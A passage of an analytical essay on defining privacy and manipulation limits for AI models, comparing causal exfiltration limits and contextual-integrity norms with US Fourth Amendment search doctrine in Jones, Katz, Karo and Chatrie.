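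Disease reporting is less of a problem. If Ana's doctor diagnoses tuberculosis and the law requires a report, the diagnosis is already outside her, so exfiltration is zero and the limit doesn't apply. Under contextual integrity, the legal duty is the transmission principle. In the second design, the law would add the report form to the boundary around healthcare, as it might add a medical certificate. None of the six roles in the imaginary clinic's policy is a health official, so the gate would block the report until the Policy Authority added one. A real conflict would arise only if the law also required a test that Ana refused.

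A fixed minimum is meant for the last case, since a causal limit defined by interventions would forbid hidden devices even in clinics where most people had come to approve of them. Under the second design, a legislature could declare each device part of the patient's body, and its pulses would then no longer count as outside influence. The gate would have nothing to check, because the device needs no records.

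However, a clinic that had to remove its devices could ask an AI to send frightening messages when patients were most anxious. The messages would reach patients through their eyes, so the limit would not apply. The norm that permitted the devices would also permit the messages, and the only way to rule them out would be to judge the norm itself illegitimate.

### What consent adds

An obvious fix is to let consent lift the limit. This works for the brain scan if Ana understood what she was agreeing to and was free to refuse. It doesn't yet work for the surgery, because she is unconscious and can't consent.

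The hospital could accept her sister's consent, follow instructions that Ana wrote last year, or presume that she would want to live. All three are reasonable, but they may lead to different decisions, and the causal structure of the operation does not determine which should prevail. The AI could also try to predict what Ana would say, but it would need detailed information about her interior, which a causal limit on exfiltration is meant to protect. Somebody would also have to decide how sure the AI must be that she would consent. If the requirement were 95%, an AI that was 94% sure would leave her to die. Whoever sets the figure has to judge whether it is worse to let somebody die or to operate on them against their will.

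Even when Ana is awake, somebody has to define valid consent. Her agreement to the scan may or may not allow the hospital to keep the images for training an AI, and it may not count at all if her manager pressured her. Under contextual norms, the answers to such questions differ between a hospital and a workplace. If a limit relies on those answers, what it permits can change when they do. For example, if a clause in every employment contract came to count as consent to the waiting-room device, the limit would permit the device even though nobody had changed the limit itself.

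Developers could reduce this risk by also fixing the conditions for consent. They might require that somebody has asked Ana about this particular act, that she can refuse without losing her job or her care, and that she can change her mind. These conditions are norms, so the minimum would no longer be purely causal, but it would be fixed in advance and protected from later drift. Emergency surgery would still need an exception, perhaps limited to restoring a patient's ability to decide for herself.

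### Two tests in American search law

American courts have decades of experience with a comparable pair of tests. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches, so judges must decide what counts as a search. For a long time they asked whether officials had trespassed on property. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line from the street was not a search, because nobody had entered the suspects' houses or offices. In *Katz*, a 1967 case about a listening device on a public telephone booth, the Court turned to whether officials had violated what later cases call a person's "reasonable expectation of privacy".

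Both tests came up in *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a satellite tracker. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones of dealing drugs. They had a warrant to fit the tracker to his wife's Jeep in the District of Columbia within ten days, but they fitted it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. It recorded the Jeep's movements for 28 days. The government argued that nobody can reasonably expect privacy on public roads.

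All nine justices found that there had been a search, but for different reasons. Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the government's physical occupation of private property to obtain information. He held that the expectations test from *Katz* had supplemented the trespass test, not replaced it. Sonia Sotomayor, who joined him, called the trespass test an "irreducible constitutional minimum" but warned that it would give little guidance about phones and cars sold with built-in trackers.

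This pair meets the three conditions fairly well. The tests can't require incompatible acts, because meeting either one is enough to make something a search. Each also decides cases the other does not. The trespass test settled *Jones* without a ruling on whether four weeks of tracking on public roads breaches anyone's expectations. The expectations test covers a wiretap that involves no trespass. Scalia justified keeping the older trespass test as a way to preserve at least the privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Samuel Alito, who wrote for the other four justices, accepted that aim.

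In *United States v. Jones*, where police had attached a GPS tracker to a car, Justice Alito objected to the majority's trespass test. He argued that attaching a tracker was not itself a search, since a tracker that nobody switches on yields no information. The majority also accepted an earlier ruling that monitoring a car on public roads is not a search. Alito found it hard to see why the two acts together should count as a search if neither did alone. *The Drug Dealer, the Narc, and the Very Tiny Constable*, a law review article, objects that the trespass test let the Court avoid a reasoned judgement about electronic surveillance. A developer could make the same mistake by proving that an assistant never bypasses anyone's senses and then treating the question of manipulation as settled.

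### The tests since *Jones*

More recent cases have depended mainly on what privacy people expect. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), police investigating a bank robbery had made Google hand over the locations of phones within 150 metres of the bank. The data covered 19 users at first, and police eventually obtained three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Five Supreme Court justices held that this was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in their phone's location, even for two hours and even when a company holds the data. They added that property law influences what people expect, and that it is "all the better" when the property and expectations approaches agree.

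Neil Gorsuch, writing alone, reached the same result on property grounds. Chatrie could edit, export and delete his location history, so Gorsuch counted it among Chatrie's "effects". Gorsuch would abandon the expectations test, partly because it is unclear whether it concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect. Contextual integrity faces a similar ambiguity when a norm both describes common behaviour and states what people ought to do.

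Critics disagree about which test is at fault. Matthew Tokson, in Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026), argues that property law is too uncertain to serve as the test and would leave browsing records and medical data unprotected if judges applied it rigorously. He adds that governments can manipulate property rights to make surveillance easier, which is also a danger in Miyazono's design. Harper (2026), in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, regrets that other justices passed up the chance to improve the law. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* criticizes the majority for calling the records "his" but giving ownership no role in the decision.

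TeachPrivacy (2026) shares many of Gorsuch's doubts about expectations but questions whether people own such data. It also asks whether some information should be out of the government's reach even with a warrant, as conversations between lawyers and clients often are. Such a rule would be closer to a fixed minimum than anything in *Jones*.

### Where the analogy fails

The trespass test depends on who owns what, and the law has always made exceptions to it, so it is not a causal limit. Officers who trespass on an open field to look for evidence are not conducting a search in the constitutional sense. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a radio beeper in a container, with the consent of its owner at the time, before Karo took delivery. The Court held that neither the installation nor the delivery was a search. Jones won partly because he already had the Jeep when agents attached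 the tracker. By the same reasoning, an assistant installed on a phone before Ana bought it might not trespass on anything of hers. Critch's formula would miss the tracker, because a Jeep's position follows from its driver's actions and exfiltration is therefore zero. *Jones* supports letting the law choose a boundary more than it supports a limit that norms cannot change.

Neither test forbids anything absolutely. If something counts as a search, officials can usually make it lawful by getting a warrant. The agents in Jones had a warrant that would have covered the tracker if they had installed it a day earlier and in the right place. An AI that treated its causal limit the same way would need somebody to approve exceptions, and approval can become routine. TeachPrivacy cites a study in which 98% of warrant requests were eventually approved, with a median review time of three minutes.

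Courts also work under easier conditions than Ana's assistant. Judges hear both sides after the event, publish reasons that others can challenge, and can leave a hard question for a later case, as the majority did in *Jones*. The assistant has to decide whether and how to reply to her manager, often within minutes, while copies of it make the same choice for other people. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it would not stop her employer or the assistant's provider from reading the note.

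The closest thing to a causal limit in these cases was an engineering change. In July 2025 Google began storing location history on users' devices instead of its servers, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. Changing the norms cannot make a company hand over data it doesn't hold. But the same barrier also blocks searches that almost everyone would want. The Court noted that police may still search location records without a warrant in a sufficiently urgent case, but that exception would not help anyone get Ana's location history from Google if she had a seizure alone in the woods.
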